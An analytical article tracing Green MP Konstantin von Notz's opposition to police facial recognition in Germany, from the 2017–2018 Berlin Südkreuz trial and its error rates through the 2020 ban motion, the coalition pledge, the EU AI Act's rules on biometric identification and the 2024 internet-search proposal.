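# Konstantin von Notz on facial recognition and biometric surveillance in public spaces

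## The Südkreuz station trial and von Notz's questions to the government, 2017–2018

Police can connect facial recognition software to cameras in public places and compare the faces of passers-by with pictures of people they want to find. Lawyers and regulators call this remote biometric identification because it identifies people at a distance and without their active involvement. The software can compare faces as the camera records them (real-time or live identification), or police can search the recordings afterwards (retrospective identification). The Federal Police, the German force responsible for borders, railway stations and airport security, began a year of live tests at Berlin's Südkreuz station in August 2017. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the Bundestag, the German parliament, opposed the technology then and still opposed it in 2026, when live recognition returned in the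 reform of the Federal Police Act.

Von Notz's party, the Greens, was in opposition throughout the Südkreuz trial. He had studied law and entered the Bundestag in October 2009. In his first term he sat on the Committee on Internal Affairs and spoke for the Green parliamentary group on home affairs and digital policy. From 2013 he was a deputy chair of the group, coordinated its bills on home and legal affairs, and led the Green members of the committee of inquiry into NSA surveillance. Since 2018 he has also sat on the Parliamentary Oversight Panel, which supervises the German intelligence services.

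### How live facial recognition works

The software first detects faces in each video frame. It measures each face and turns the measurements into a biometric template, which is a set of numbers. It then compares the new template with all those in a reference database, as Berlin's data protection commissioner explained when the trial began (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, 2017, *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung*). Each comparison yields a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator, the software raises an alert, and a police officer looks at both pictures and decides what to do.

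No threshold separates true matches from false ones perfectly, because their scores overlap. Two pictures of one person never produce identical templates, since light, angle and expression change, and two strangers may look very much alike. A low threshold catches more of the people in the database but also flags more strangers. The weekly Jungle World wrote in an article on the trial that a strict threshold lets too many wanted people slip through. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the police need better software or better pictures.

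Two figures describe the result. The hit rate is the share of appearances by people in the database that the system correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the database whom it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are wrong can be far higher than the false positive rate, with which it is easily confused, because almost nobody who walks through a station is on a wanted list.

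### A year of tests at one station

The government described the set-up in its reply to the Greens, *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten und Echtzeitüberwachung von Verhalten* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2017). From 1 August 2017 the Federal Police ran three rented facial recognition systems on video from the railway company Deutsche Bahn's existing station cameras. The reference database held photographs of 275 volunteers. Any adult who regularly used Südkreuz could sign up. Markings on floors and doors showed which areas had facial recognition, so that other travellers could avoid the cameras.

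The volunteers carried transponders, and a separate receiver logged when each of them crossed the recognition area. This gave the police an independent list of the appearances the software should have flagged, which they needed to calculate its hit rate.

On 15 December 2017 the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, extended the trial by six months. Associated Press' *Germany extends facial recognition test at rail station* (2017) reported his interim figures: a hit rate above 70 per cent and a wrong match in under 1 per cent of cases. He wanted the system at railway stations and airports nationwide if the second half went well. DW's *Facial recognition surveillance test extended* gave a different error rate, 0.3 per cent of matches, which is a share of alerts rather than of passers-by. That share looks implausible given the counts the government later published.

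In the first phase, the database held good-quality portraits of the volunteers. From February 2018, the second phase used poorer images of them, taken from the station's own surveillance cameras. Deutscher Bundestag's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (2018), a later government answer, lists 312 participants in the first phase and 201 in the second. It names the products as AnyVision, BioSurveillance from Herta Security, and OT-Morpho, whose maker became IDEMIA during the trial. The itemised costs add up to about €261,000, excluding staff.

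Critics doubted from the start that such a test could predict much about real use. FIfF (2017), an association of computer professionals, pointed out that a permanent system would leave travellers no unmonitored area, while fugitives could defeat it by wearing sunglasses or a cap, or by looking down at their phones. The volunteers in the trial had no reason to try to evade the cameras.

### The interpellation of July 2017

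Four days before the trial began, von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2017) put 40 questions to the government in *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten und Echtzeitüberwachung von Verhalten*. This minor interpellation, a set of written questions from a parliamentary group that the government must answer in writing, is the main record of von Notz's position on the trial in 2017 and 2018. He was the first of nine members who signed it by name, but the whole Green group submitted it, so the wording can't be credited to him alone. Most of the paper consists of questions, though four of the 40 begin with "does the government share the view that" and strongly suggest that the group held that view. The preamble cites the conference of German data protection commissioners, which had warned in March 2017 that facial recognition could completely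 destroy the freedom to move anonymously in public.

Question 25 asked what recognition rate would count as success, also in comparison with an earlier police trial in Mainz. *Face Recognition Test Results* (Schneier, 2007) reports that the police there tried three systems on 200 travellers and reached 60 per cent recognition at best and 30 per cent on average. The ministry replied that success did not depend on particular rates, and that it would regard the trial as successful if it found significant added value for the Federal Police's work. Question 32 asked how the ministry would tell success from failure. The ministry answered that the question did not arise, because the test would yield useful knowledge in any case.

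This position has some merit, because whether a system helps the police depends on more than one percentage, for instance on how much work the false alerts cause. The ministry did not set a limit for that either, and by November 2018 it still could not put a figure on the extra work. Because no criterion was fixed in advance, hardly any result could have counted as a failure. De Maizière himself argued from rates when they were favourable. When the trial was extended, he called the interim result "a very good number" and much better than that of ten years before, according to DW.

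Question 11 asked for a breakdown of the volunteers by sex, nationality, skin colour and other characteristics. The government gave none and referred to its introductory remarks, which list only two criteria for volunteers, adulthood and regular use of the station. When the Left Party's parliamentary group asked again in 2018, the government called the volunteers a "mirror image" of the station's travellers but again gave no breakdown. It told the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) that it had no evidence of discriminatory tendencies in the trial, but without error rates for separate groups it was unlikely to have any. The trial therefore does not show whether the three systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned people or with women.

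In question 21, the Greens asked whether the government could rule out that the project would affect how people used the station, and whether the project would look for such changes. They were worried about a chilling effect, a change in lawful behaviour caused by the feeling of being watched. The government answered that it could not predict travellers' behaviour and that the project did not include a study of it. The trial therefore produced no evidence for or against a chilling effect. A demonstration would be a better place to study the effect than a station, since most people who pass through a station have little choice about it.

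In Question 39, the Greens asked whether a mathematically derived match could lead police to prejudge a person, and how much weight the government gave to the psychological effect of seemingly objective findings. The government replied that this too was outside the project. In October 2018 the head of the Federal Police, Dieter Romann, defended the technology, saying it made offenders easier to recognise and arrest without additional police checks. The ministry added that the systems should only alert and that an officer would assess every alert. Yet in its answer to the Left on the results, Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), the government conceded that the trial had not tested whether officers recognise false matches on the monitor.

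In question 34, the Greens also asked whether the government planned to use the technology outside stations, for example in shopping centres. The government said only that it would evaluate further steps in the light of the results. Four months later, with half the trial still to run, de Maizière announced his plans for stations and airports. In question 35, the Greens asked whether the authorities were building large picture collections as reference databases for searches on existing cameras. The government said no, and that the database contained only the volunteers.

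### What the systems achieved

The Interior Ministry published the Federal Police's final report on 11 October 2018. The police concluded that two of the three systems were suitable for practical use. They also argued that software could compensate for the drop in an officer's attention to detail after 20 minutes at a monitor.

The police also evaluated a "combined system" that used the results of all three products. In OR mode, an alert from any one product is enough, which raises both the hit rate and the number of false alerts. In AND mode, the products must agree before the system issues an alert, which lowers both. In the first phase, the combined system had a hit rate of 76.7 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.67 per cent, while the individual products averaged a hit rate of 68.5 per cent. In the second phase, OR mode reached a hit rate of over 80 per cent with 0.34 per cent false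 positives, while AND mode had a hit rate of about two thirds with 0.00018 per cent false positives. These rates come from the Left's summary of the final report, which introduces the party's questions in the Deutscher Bundestag paper of November 2018.

The government's answers in that paper give counts for the weeks that the police had checked by hand. In the first half-year, the three systems produced 4,397 false positives and 767 misses among roughly 930,000 people. In the second, they produced 6,760 false positives and 567 misses among roughly 2,010,000. The false positive rate for the second phase is therefore 0.34 per cent, which matches the reported OR figure. The rate for the first is 0.47 per cent, below the reported 0.67. The government did not explain the difference, but it might have averaged daily rates instead of dividing the totals.

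The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, called the results unconvincing and accused the police of deliberately embellishing and even manipulating them to look less disastrous. The Left also criticised the results, pointing out that the headline hit rate was for three products combined, while a single product missed nearly a third of the appearances. It added that in the second phase the cameras only had to recognise people from pictures taken by the same cameras, which is easier than using pictures taken elsewhere. The government answered that other stations had similar cameras, so it saw no effect on the test. This does not quite answer the objection, because the police did not test pictures from anywhere else.

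The charge of manipulation seems too strong for this evidence. The final report separated the modes and phases, and critics could take their numbers from it. The complaint about presentation is fairer, because a minister who quotes the OR mode's hit rate should also quote its false positives.

Short summaries of the trial have since mixed up its figures. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) gives one person in 200 wrongly flagged and 600 false reports a day. One in 200 is close to the rate calculated from the government's counts for the first phase, but 600 a day matches the Left's estimate, which applied 0.67 per cent to an assumed 90,000 passengers. The Austrian newspaper Kurier gave a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and 179,000 travellers a day, while the government's figure for travellers is 106,000.

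### How many alerts would be right

The practical meaning of these rates depends on how many wanted people pass the cameras, which nobody knows. If five of the 106,000 daily passengers were wanted and the cameras saw every passenger exactly once, the expected number of false alerts per day would be 105,995 times the false positive rate, and the expected number of correct alerts would be five times the hit rate.

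| Test phase and mode | Hit rate | False positive rate | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, combined system | 76.7% | 0.67% | about 710 | 3.8 | 0.5% |
| Phase 2, OR mode | 80% | 0.34% | about 360 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Phase 2, AND mode | 67% | 0.00018% | 0.2 | 3.3 | 95% |

At the first-phase rates, officers would have to look at nearly 190 alerts to find one wanted person. If they stopped even a tenth of those wrongly flagged, they would check about 70 innocent travellers a day at one station. The trial cameras captured only about 26,000 people a day, which would cut the false alerts to about 174 a day. But so few cameras would also miss most of the wanted people, so the share of correct alerts would stay much the same.

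Critics of the trial have given too little weight to the AND mode. Any police force could handle one false alert in five days, although the system would miss one wanted person in three. These results call for some caution, because a rate of 0.00018 per cent among two million people means only about four false alerts, too few for a precise estimate, and the second phase used the favourable pictures described above. A larger database would also make each passer-by more likely to resemble somebody in it. The final report mentions the 600 or so people at liberty whom the police regard as potential terrorists, three times the number of volunteers in that phase. But even if the true rate were ten times higher, there would be two false alerts a day and most alerts would still be correct.

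The Federal Police leaned towards the OR mode. They argued in their report that accepting more false positives could significantly raise the chance of finding a wanted person, and the government defended the mode as a possible tool after a terrorist attack or when one was imminent. Whether the system produced hundreds of false alerts a day would thus depend on the chosen setting. Objections to facial recognition based on its errors would weaken if the errors became rarer. The Greens had asked about errors, but they based their preamble on anonymity, which a system that made no mistakes would, if anything, threaten more.

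### The missing legal basis

This is why question 38 remained relevant the longest. It asked whether the government agreed that the planned use of facial recognition was unlawful because existing statutes did not provide a sufficiently clear and specific legal basis. The Greens' question concerned the right to informational self-determination, which the Constitutional Court derived from the constitution. Under this right, people may in principle decide for themselves how others disclose and use their personal data. The state may restrict it only under a law that sets out when and how far.

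The ministry's answer covered only the trial. It based the recording on section 27 of the Federal Police Act, which covers ordinary video surveillance, and the comparison with the database on the volunteers' consent. Other travellers had not consented, but the software still had to measure their faces to establish that they were not in the database. In their case, the ministry pointed to the signs, the ways around the cameras and the short storage periods. It later argued that a comparison without legal consequences for anyone did not intrude on their rights much more than a normal camera does.

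In September 2018 the FDP countered this reasoning with a 2008 Constitutional Court ruling on cameras that read number plates and check them against police files. The FDP took the ruling to mean that automated comparison needs its own legal authority. If that holds for number plates, it must hold even more strongly for faces, which people cannot replace. The German Bar Association and the Bundestag's research service had also treated automated analysis as a separate and serious intrusion.

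Opponents differed on how much this proved about the trial itself. The campaign alliance Endstation (2018) held in *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* that the test had been illegal from the beginning. The Bar Association's president, Ulrich Schellenberg, was more careful, telling Constanze Kurz (2018) in *Seehofer soll die Ergebnisse des Tests am Südkreuz transparent machen* that his association mainly objected to the live operation likely to follow, when the people scanned could no longer be called volunteers. He also doubted the benefit, because Anis Amri, who carried out the 2016 attack on a Berlin Christmas market, had deliberately let a station camera film him, and recognising him would not have stopped him.

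The government gave way on live operation. In August 2018 it had said it would examine whether the Federal Police Act needed amending. Two months later, the Bundesministerium des Innern (2018) accepted in its answer to the FDP, *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung*, that live use would affect informational self-determination. It promised to propose a specific law, with conditions and limits, if the government decided to introduce the technology. This was close to the position implied in question 38, though the ministry never withdrew its claim that the trial had been lawful.

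In late November 2018 the government said it had not yet decided on live operation. The law still neither expressly allowed the technology nor forbade it when von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues (2020) asked the Bundestag to rule it out in *Freiheit und Rechtsstaatlichkeit erhalten*. Their arguments included the error rates from Südkreuz.

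## The 2020 motion to ban facial recognition in public places

### The withdrawn clause

The Greens were reacting to a draft reform of the Federal Police Act. The interior ministry (BMI), by then under Horst Seehofer, wanted to let the Federal Police use live facial recognition at 135 railway stations and 14 airports. When someone requested the list of sites under the Freedom of Information Act, the BMI (2020) replied on 22 January that publishing it could harm internal security. Two days later Seehofer announced that he would remove the clause from the draft.

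Seehofer still thought the technology could make a "valuable contribution" to police work, but spoke of difficult legal and practical questions. A spokesman said the ministry had not changed its mind or ruled out the idea. According to Statewatch's *German authorities improve face recognition*, the ministry also believed that section 27 of the existing act, which covers ordinary cameras, already allowed software to evaluate the images. This is hard to reconcile with its 2018 promise to propose a specific law before any live operation. It also meant that deleting the clause might do little to prevent the use of facial recognition.

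Pressure for a ban was growing. The federal data protection commissioner had just called for an EU-wide ban on state use, and a leaked paper showed that the European Commission was considering a ban of three to five years. Saskia Esken, co-leader of the Social Democrats (SPD), also recommended a European ban, although her party governed with Seehofer's Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU).

### The argument and the five demands

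Von Notz was the first of 17 members who signed the motion of 29 January 2020 by name, and the whole Green group submitted it. Such a motion asks the Bundestag to take a position and to call on the government to act, but cannot itself change the law. Von Notz and colleagues argued from five premises:

1. Democracy needs public places that are largely unwatched, because people cannot exchange opinions freely without them.
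2. Facial recognition threatens to make everyone in those places identifiable at any moment.
3. People who feel constantly watched change their behaviour, and their personal freedom and political participation suffer.
4. Nobody has shown empirically that video surveillance makes public places safer.
5. Recognition errors harm innocent people, may entrench discrimination and tie up officers whom the Federal Police urgently need.

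They wanted the Bundestag to call on the government to:

1. drop its plan to legalise police use of facial recognition, and of other biometric methods of identification, in publicly accessible places;
2. delete the clause from the draft without replacing it;
3. present a bill banning biometric recognition that makes people identifiable in public places without specific grounds;
4. seek an equivalent ban in the EU, and a clarification that businesses like Clearview AI, an American face search company, violate European data protection law;
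5. provide an independent scientific evaluation of the risks to privacy in public places, including the effects on society as a whole.

### What the ban would have left open

The scope of the proposed ban depends heavily on the words "without specific grounds" (*anlasslos*). Permanent scanning at a station is the clearest case. After an attack, however, the police might scan faces at one station for two days to find a known suspect. That operation would have specific grounds, but hardly any of the people scanned would have given cause for it. The Greens did not explain whether grounds for the operation are enough or whether the people scanned must have given cause themselves.

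Others have used the idea in both senses. In *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*, Engel applies it to the operation, contrasting Südkreuz with the border city of Görlitz, where police use recognition cameras against serious crime for a limited time and a specific cause. In the Bundestag debate of 30 January, Ute Vogt of the SPD applied it to the people scanned, calling recognition in public places a check without grounds (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografischer Bericht*, 2020).

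On the narrower reading, a government could have complied with the proposed ban and still allowed live searches for particular suspects. Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber (2021), in *Gesichtserkennung*, a study from a Bavarian research institute, say a law allowing such searches would have to require a concrete danger to life, limb, liberty or the existence of the state, or an investigation into an especially serious crime. A judge would have to authorise each operation, and police could scan only in narrowly defined places for as long as the danger or the investigation lasted. They also recommend a moratorium until the public has debated the matter.

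The Greens also left retrospective identification largely open. They accepted in the motion that recordings can help to identify and convict offenders, but did not say whether police may search them with recognition software. Hamburg's police had done this on a large scale after the riots at the 2017 G20 summit. They combined their own footage with recordings from stations, the internet and private individuals, and computed face templates, reportedly more than 100,000. The city's data protection commissioner ordered them to delete the database, but an administrative court found the order unlawful, as Engel recounts. The court considered a very general clause of data protection law a sufficient legal basis. Bauer and colleagues doubt this and think that parliament must decide on such searches, though they do not object in principle to comparing a filmed suspect with police databases. According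 to Monroy, German police identified over 2,100 people with facial recognition in 2019, twice as many as the year before. The Greens did not ask the government to end this practice.

### Thousands of false records a day

In the motion, the Greens wrote that the error rates from Südkreuz meant thousands of false records a day. They cited the Chaos Computer Club but did not say how many stations the estimate covered. It is too high for Südkreuz alone, where even the worst rates imply only hundreds of false alerts a day, and probably too low for all 149 planned sites if the police chose the OR mode. Manuel Höferlin of the FDP applied a rate of 0.5 per cent to Germany's 20 largest stations and got 20,000 to 25,000 false alerts a day.

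The CDU/CSU responded by citing a false-alert rate of 0.00018 per cent, the trial's result in AND mode, from which Michael Kuffer calculated seven false alerts a day. The rate does come from the trial, although Höferlin called it wrong. Kuffer's calculation is about right for four to five million passengers a day, the number that Höferlin's own estimate implies. None of the CDU/CSU speakers mentioned how many wanted people this mode would miss, or that the Federal Police preferred the OR mode.

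Engel gives an average false positive rate of 0.07 per cent for the individual products in the second phase. At that rate, a single product would produce roughly 3,000 false alerts a day at the same 20 stations, which is between the two estimates. (For the combined system, he cites higher hit rates than the Left did, 84.9 and 91.2 per cent, but the same false positive rates.) The Greens' figure is therefore plausible for a national system, though the word "records" is questionable, because whether a false alert leaves a record depends on what the law lets the police store.

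Better software would answer most of this objection, because with fewer false alerts the police would stop fewer innocent people and waste less time. Discrimination is harder to judge. Thorsten Frei of the CDU/CSU called the technology free of discrimination and said there were no findings to the contrary, but the Südkreuz trial had not settled the question. Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left pointed to studies from elsewhere that had found more errors for people who are not white or not male.

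### What would remain if the software made no mistakes

The Greens' first three premises do not depend on facial recognition making errors. Bauer and colleagues likewise argue that even 100 per cent reliable software would not automatically be lawful.

Mathias Middelberg of the CDU/CSU replied most directly to this part of the argument. He said the system would compare each face with pictures of terrorists and serious offenders, and delete the image within seconds if there was no match. Police would identify nobody else, he argued, so nobody's anonymity was at risk. He added that Berlin's trams already stored video of passengers for 10 to 14 days.

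As Middelberg said, a passer-by who is not in the database stays nameless. This protection depends entirely on the choice of database and the deletion rule, and a later majority could change both without replacing any cameras. Uli Grötsch of the SPD shared this worry and compared the technology to a door that nobody would be able to close again.

The Constitutional Court had also rejected part of Middelberg's reasoning in December 2018, when it ruled again on cameras that check number plates. Konstantin Kuhle of the FDP reminded the Bundestag that, under this ruling, capturing the data restricts people's rights even without a match. Engel concludes from the ruling that police would need at least a sufficiently concrete reason to scan faces, and would have to be protecting interests of considerable weight.

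However, the ruling does not prohibit every use. Engel argues that even permanent recognition at a station would probably not breach the constitution's ban on total surveillance, because the state would monitor people only there. This weakens the second premise. Cameras at 149 sites would not make everyone identifiable at any moment, although a commuter might pass them twice a day. The Greens were describing what a much larger network could do.

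Middelberg and Kuffer also compared the cameras to the eyes of a patrolling officer, and Kuffer compared them to binoculars. Their colleague Christoph de Vries weakened the comparison with an officer by arguing that no officer can remember hundreds of wanted pictures. That is a good argument for the technology's usefulness, but it also explains why the technology is more intrusive than a patrol, since the software compares every passer-by with every picture.

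The Greens used Clearview AI to show how far identification could go. The company had collected pictures from the internet, mostly from social media profiles, and sold searches of them to companies and authorities. The motion puts its database at almost three billion people, but about three billion pictures is more plausible. The Left used that figure in its questions in the Bundesregierung's *Nutzung von Anwendungen der Firma Clearview AI durch Interpol*, and von Notz himself spoke of several billion photos in the debate.

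Middelberg protested that Clearview had nothing to do with the planned comparison against police files, which was true of the draft law. But the database matters a great deal, since a camera connected to Clearview's collection could identify people whom no authority is looking for. The clarification the Greens wanted from the EU would have added little. Bauer and colleagues consider such services illegal already, because the people in the pictures have not consented, and they think the difficulty is enforcing the law.

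### The evidence for chilling effects

The third premise is a claim about behaviour, and the Greens did not support it with a study. André Hahn of the Left also argued in the debate that people who feel watched will think twice about which demonstration they attend, and he cited no research either. Bauer and colleagues mention chilling effects only as a possible result of recognition. The Südkreuz trial had not measured them. The Greens seem to have recognised the gap, since they demanded an evaluation that would cover the effects on society.

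A good study would have to compare attendance at similar events or places with and without facial recognition. Surveys are weaker evidence, because people may say they would stay away and then come anyway. In a lawsuit against biometric video surveillance in Frankfurt, board members of an advice centre argue that the surveillance intimidates their clients and so endangers the centre's work (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main*, 2026). This is one party's claim in a dispute, but counting clients before and after the surveillance began could test it.

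The federal ban proposed in the 2020 motion would probably not have fully bound state police forces, because Germany's states make their own police laws. The Frankfurt police, for example, rely on Hesse's police law. When Seehofer withdrew his clause, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former FDP justice minister, warned in *Mehr Überwachung führt nicht zu mehr Sicherheit* against introducing the technology through the back door at state level.

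The legal argument requires less proof. In the passage that Kuhle read to the Bundestag, the Constitutional Court says that being able to move about without feeling constantly watched is part of a free society. The court thus gives weight to the feeling itself, whether or not anyone has measured a change in behaviour.

Frei unintentionally gave the premise some support by arguing that recognition cameras would deter crime in general, much as the criminal law does. Höferlin asked whether Frei meant that people behave properly when the state captures their faces, and Frei said he had been misunderstood. But deterrence works only if people know about the cameras and act differently because of them. Cameras that keep some thieves away may also keep some protesters away, though how many of each is unknown.

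### The debate of 30 January

Frei and his colleagues argued that freedom requires security and that citizens have a right not to become victims of crime. Kuffer said that police mostly use video after a crime because officers cannot watch all their screens at once, and that automatic detection would let them intervene in time. De Vries reported that crime at Hamburg's urban railway stations had fallen by more than half since the Federal Police began watching them on 200 screens, but that figure concerns ordinary cameras, and he gave no comparison with stations that lacked them.

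Frei also said that the public clearly wanted the technology within defined limits. *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung im öffentlichen Raum* (Bauer, 2021) cites a 2020 survey that found no majority on either side, with 39 per cent of respondents against facial recognition technology, 37 per cent for it and 24 per cent neither.

The Greens' motion had reported speculation that Seehofer's withdrawal of the clause was tactical. In his speech, von Notz went further and called it a purely tactical manoeuvre to get other controversial powers, such as secret online searches of computers, through the cabinet. He also accused Seehofer of having already agreed with the CDU/CSU group to put the clause back later. He offered no proof of this, but Frei had just told the Bundestag that introducing the power before the next election remained the group's goal.

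He said it was certain that the technology had an enormous error rate, intruded deeply on the rights of innocent people and brought no security benefit. The last claim goes beyond the evidence, because the trial had shown that the software could find many of the volunteers, but not whether it would help police catch more offenders. He had a stronger case when he rejected a suggestion from the CDU/CSU that facial recognition might have helped against the 2016 Christmas market attack. He said the authorities had known a lot about Anis Amri and had failed to act on it.

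Von Notz called the technology "totalitarian" and demanded a legal ban across Europe. The motion's ban covered only identification without specific grounds, but his demand did not include that limit. He also said that the technology called the presumption of innocence into question by treating everyone as a potential terrorist. Middelberg dismissed comparisons with China and talk of the instruments of dictatorships as nonsense.

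The FDP had submitted its own motion, and von Notz called the two motions largely identical. Both rejected the government's plan, but the FDP asked for a moratorium and a right to anonymity in public. Kuhle said this right had limits and that the state must be able to identify wanted or dangerous people.

The SPD was sceptical of the technology but did not back the Green motion. Vogt thanked Seehofer for removing the clause and wanted to discuss the subject separately from the police reform. Grötsch noted that the coalition had only agreed to examine the technology. Jens Zimmermann, also of the SPD, reminded the Greens that their coalition with the CDU in Hesse had introduced software from the American company Palantir that combines police databases.

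The Bundestag referred both motions to committee that day without voting on their substance. The interior committee reported on them on 9 June 2021, together with a Federal Police bill from the coalition (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat*, 2021). The parliamentary term ended that autumn without a ban. Bauer and colleagues noted in November 2021 that the police still had no legal basis for live recognition. The SPD's resistance inside the coalition probably did more to prevent one than a motion from the opposition. In December 2021 the Greens joined the federal government.

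## The coalition pledge, the EU AI Act and the security package, 2021–2024

After the September 2021 election, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP negotiated a coalition. Von Notz led the Greens in the working group on home affairs and civil rights, opposite Christine Lambrecht of the SPD and Wolfgang Kubicki of the FDP. All three parties had opposed or doubted Seehofer's plan in 2020, so facial recognition was probably not among the hardest subjects.

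### What the coalition promised

In the coalition agreement's passage on artificial intelligence, the parties said they wanted European law to rule out "biometric recognition in public places". In the chapter on home affairs, they rejected "the use of biometric capture for surveillance purposes" and promised a right to anonymity in public places and on the internet. The second passage fell within the remit of von Notz's working group, though all three parties had to agree on the wording.

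In 2020 the Greens had demanded both a federal and a European ban. The coalition agreement kept only the European one, which needed the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of the member states. The coalition could have passed a federal ban with its own majority. An EU ban would have been stronger, though, because it would also have bound the police of the German states, and no later Bundestag majority could have repealed it. The agreement did not say what the coalition would do if the EU refused.

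The pledge went further than the motion in one respect, because it did not contain the words "without specific grounds". Von Notz and colleagues had used those words in the motion, which left it unclear whether police could still scan a station for a particular suspect. The second commitment is vaguer, since people can disagree about whether police looking for one murder suspect are carrying out "surveillance".

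### Germany's position in the EU negotiations

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Its draft banned real-time identification by the police, with exceptions. The German government set out its position in a paper dated 8 November 2022 for the Council, where the member states negotiate. It wanted to rule out real-time identification but insisted that European law must not exclude retrospective identification, for example when police evaluate evidence. The civil rights organisation Digitalcourage obtained and published the paper. The news site Basic Thinking called the position a breach of the coalition agreement, which it read as demanding a ban without exceptions.

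The charge is sound for the first commitment, because software that searches yesterday's recordings from a station still recognises people in a public place. Had the government replied that evaluating evidence is not surveillance, it would have answered only the second commitment. The government also had a practical reason for its position, since German police already relied on retrospective recognition. The Greens' 2020 motion had not sought to change that practice, so the government's position contradicted the coalition agreement more clearly than it did the motion.

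In December 2022 Germany accepted the Council's common position, although AlgorithmWatch warned of dangerous loopholes. Basic Thinking pointed out that Germany had less influence after that, because the negotiations were then between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. The Parliament voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on real-time identification, but the final text kept exceptions for the police.

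Von Notz appears to have said little in public about the Act while the EU was negotiating it. In his August 2024 statements on facial recognition, he relied on the coalition agreement and the constitution, not on the Act.

### What Article 5 prohibits and what it allows

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5 forbids real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, unless the police strictly need it for one of three purposes:

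1. to find particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
3. to locate or identify someone suspected of one of 16 listed types of crime, if national law punishes it with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

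Even then, the police may use the software only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and they must limit the operation in time and place. They have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain permission from a court or an independent authority. In urgent cases they can start without permission, but must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they have to stop and delete the data. A decision that harms someone's legal position may not be based on a match alone.

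Under these rules, a government could hardly justify permanent scanning at 135 stations, but a two-day search for a known attacker at one station might well be lawful. In *Mehr Sicherheit mit KI-Gesichtserkennung?*, Trautmann reports two weaknesses that the Austrian lawyer Daniela Birnbauer sees in the safeguards. The EU has no common definition of the 16 crimes, so each state's law determines what falls under them. Judges also have to weigh every case by rather unclear criteria, and Birnbauer fears that some will do so superficially and give stock reasons.

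A member state that wants to use the exceptions must first pass a law, and it may choose stricter rules or adopt none of the exceptions. German police could not rely on them until the Bundestag passed such a law, so the coalition could keep live recognition out of German stations by not legislating. A later majority could change that, and the question returned with the Federal Police Act in 2026.

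The Act's rules for retrospective identification are looser, treating it as a high-risk use rather than a prohibited one. Police need a link to a specific crime, the threat of one or a missing person, but the crime need not be serious. They must request permission from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. Member states may adopt stricter rules here too.

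The boundary between real-time and retrospective identification therefore matters. According to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*, police in Saxony used a camera system that could process the faces of drivers and passengers "with a time delay of a few seconds". The Act counts short delays as real time to stop police from avoiding the ban in this way, but sets no limit in seconds or minutes.

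Article 5 also prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. It concerns companies like Clearview AI, but in 2024 the ban also became an obstacle for the German government.

### No national ban

On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act, 17 organisations asked the members of the Bundestag to ban all remote biometric identification in Germany. They argued in Humanistische Union's *Offener Brief* (2024) that a national ban was now the right way to keep the coalition's promise, since the EU had not adopted the full ban the coalition wanted. They pointed out that the Act expressly allows stricter national rules for both real-time and retrospective identification.

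The government's reform of the Federal Data Protection Act, which was already before the Bundestag, could have contained such a ban. The interior committee heard experts on the bill on 24 June 2024. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung*, written for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, Ruf (2024) singled out exceptions that the bill would widen. The coalition collapsed in November before the Bundestag had passed the reform, so it did not lead to a ban.

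EU law would have allowed such a ban, but like the one demanded in 2020, it would not have fully bound the state police. To cover state police criminal investigations, the coalition would also have had to amend the Code of Criminal Procedure. The amendment it proposed in autumn 2024 would instead have permitted a form of facial recognition.

### Faeser's plan to search the internet

In August 2024 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser of the SPD, proposed biometric internet comparison. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and the Federal Police would start with a picture of someone they wanted to identify or find, such as a still from an Islamic State video, and use software to compare the face with pictures on social networks. A match could give investigators a name, a place or an acquaintance to question. The ministry stressed that it did not plan real-time recognition at stations.

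The arrest of Daniela Klette in February 2024 had increased the pressure for such a power. Klette, a former member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for 30 years. Months before the arrest, the journalist Michael Colborne had found pictures of her with Berlin dance groups using PimEyes, a commercial face search engine. The detectives' association BDK argued that police should not have to avoid online tools that research networks can use. Biometric Update credits facial recognition with the arrest, but Colborne's search does not prove that the police found Klette that way.

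Von Notz responded with his clearest defence of the pledge in an interview with the news network RND, which Aussiedlerbote's *Green politicians criticize facial recognition software* reproduces. He said he shared the aim of fighting terrorism, but that the coalition agreement clearly rejected biometric capture for surveillance in public spaces "for good reason". He added that online surveillance raised equally profound constitutional questions, because people do not give up their constitutional rights by posting on a social network.

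Von Notz had narrowed the pledge slightly by tying it to public spaces. The sentence in the agreement that rejects biometric capture for surveillance does not mention public spaces, and the next sentence promises anonymity on the internet as well as in public. His wording made it easier for the ministry to reply that its plan did not concern public spaces.

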